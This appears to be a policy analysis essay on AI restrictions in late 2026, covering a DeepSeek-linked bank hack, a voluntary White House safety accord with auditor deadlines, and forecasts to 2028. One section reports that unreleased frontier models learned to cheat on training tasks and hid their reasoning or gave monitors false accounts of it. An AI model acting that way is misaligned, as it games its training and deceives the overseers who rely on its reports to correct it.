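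A serious incident could make the security risk feel as immediate as a utility bill. In late September and early October, hackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House committees cite public reports that the hackers used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. But an attack using an open-weight model strengthens the case for limiting Chinese models more than the case for limiting hosted American ones. American companies could use it to argue that their own controlled products are safer.

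### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of safety promises. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the promises as voluntary. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that oversees the accord. This gives a leading role in AI policy to an official whose job does not include promoting exports.

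The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force and the companies agreed on dates for four of its central goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). By 31 December, each company must have both an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

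*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. The companies will also choose their own auditors, who have a reason to be lenient if they hope to keep their clients. The accord therefore requires little that would reduce sales, which is partly why it is politically easy to sustain. It may matter more as preparation for a law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering binding rules. If they are adopted, the companies would already have the staff, auditors and written standards that the rules would require.

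The companies have a commercial reason to accept an outside audit. At the signing, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended. After the November elections, companies may find an audit less burdensome than a hostile Congress.

### Why companies might hold models back themselves

Some of the pressure for restriction now comes from inside the laboratories. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some learn to cheat on the tasks that train them, and the most advanced have hidden their reasoning or given monitors a false account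 of it. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some want to stop training new ones.

Keeping a model internal also has commercial advantages. A company can use the model for its own research or sell the results of the model's work in science and business, and rivals can't train their models on its answers. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Employees who spoke to Mills still feared that executives would choose profit.

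A company that holds back alone loses customers to competitors that don't. That gives even a cautious company a reason to want limits on everyone. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, and Altman publicly praised the proposal. The proposal could be sincere and still suit OpenAI, whose sales had stopped growing while Anthropic's surged.

A rule that requires testing only before release would also not cover models that a company uses internally but never releases. The company could comply fully while running its most dangerous system on its own servers.

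### What to expect by the end of 2028

The people and groups in this dispute would expect different things from the next two years. Representative Greg Casar was talking about the coming years, but the other expectations below are inferences from each position.

| Who | Position | What should happen by the end of 2028 if they are right |
|---|---|---|
| Graylin and Rosenwasser | Export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading | Foreign models match whatever American companies withhold, and support for limits by destination fades |
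| Mark Montgomery, Foundation for Defense of Democracies | Companies choose the lower upfront cost and ignore security | American firms keep adopting Chinese models unless a law stops them |
| Leading the Future | One light national rulebook should replace state laws | Congress overrides state AI laws without adding strict testing |
| Public First | AI needs stronger safeguards | Some of the voluntary testing and auditing becomes compulsory |
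| Greg Casar, Congressional Progressive Caucus | The data-centre revolt is an "early tremor" | AI is a bigger issue in the 2028 elections, and more candidates promise to restrict it |

A national ban on building or selling frontier models is the restriction least likely to last. It would cost the most, and Chinese developers could carry on unless their government joined in. Team Human, a campaign that began in autumn 2026, wants an international agreement to slow AI down, which would address that problem but needs Beijing's consent. Local bans on data centres are much easier to sustain, though companies can often build somewhere else.

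Limits on sales to China will probably survive through 2028 in some form, because Nvidia has shown that an American company can thrive without that market. Limits that also cut off allies are less likely to last, because they would cost much more and would push European customers towards the alternatives their governments already want.

Tiered access looks durable as a way of selling models, but the models in the restricted tier will change. Once a free Chinese model can do what Mythos does, approved users gain little from their special access, and Anthropic has a strong case for selling Mythos to everyone. The restricted tier can last only if each new generation of models has abilities worth withholding.

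Required testing is the restriction most likely to last, since companies already accept it and a month's delay costs them much less than a ban would. But officials can keep the requirement while letting every model pass, so its survival won't show that it still restricts anything. Better signs will be how often a test delays a launch or forces a company to change a model, and whether examiners can test the models that companies use only internally.
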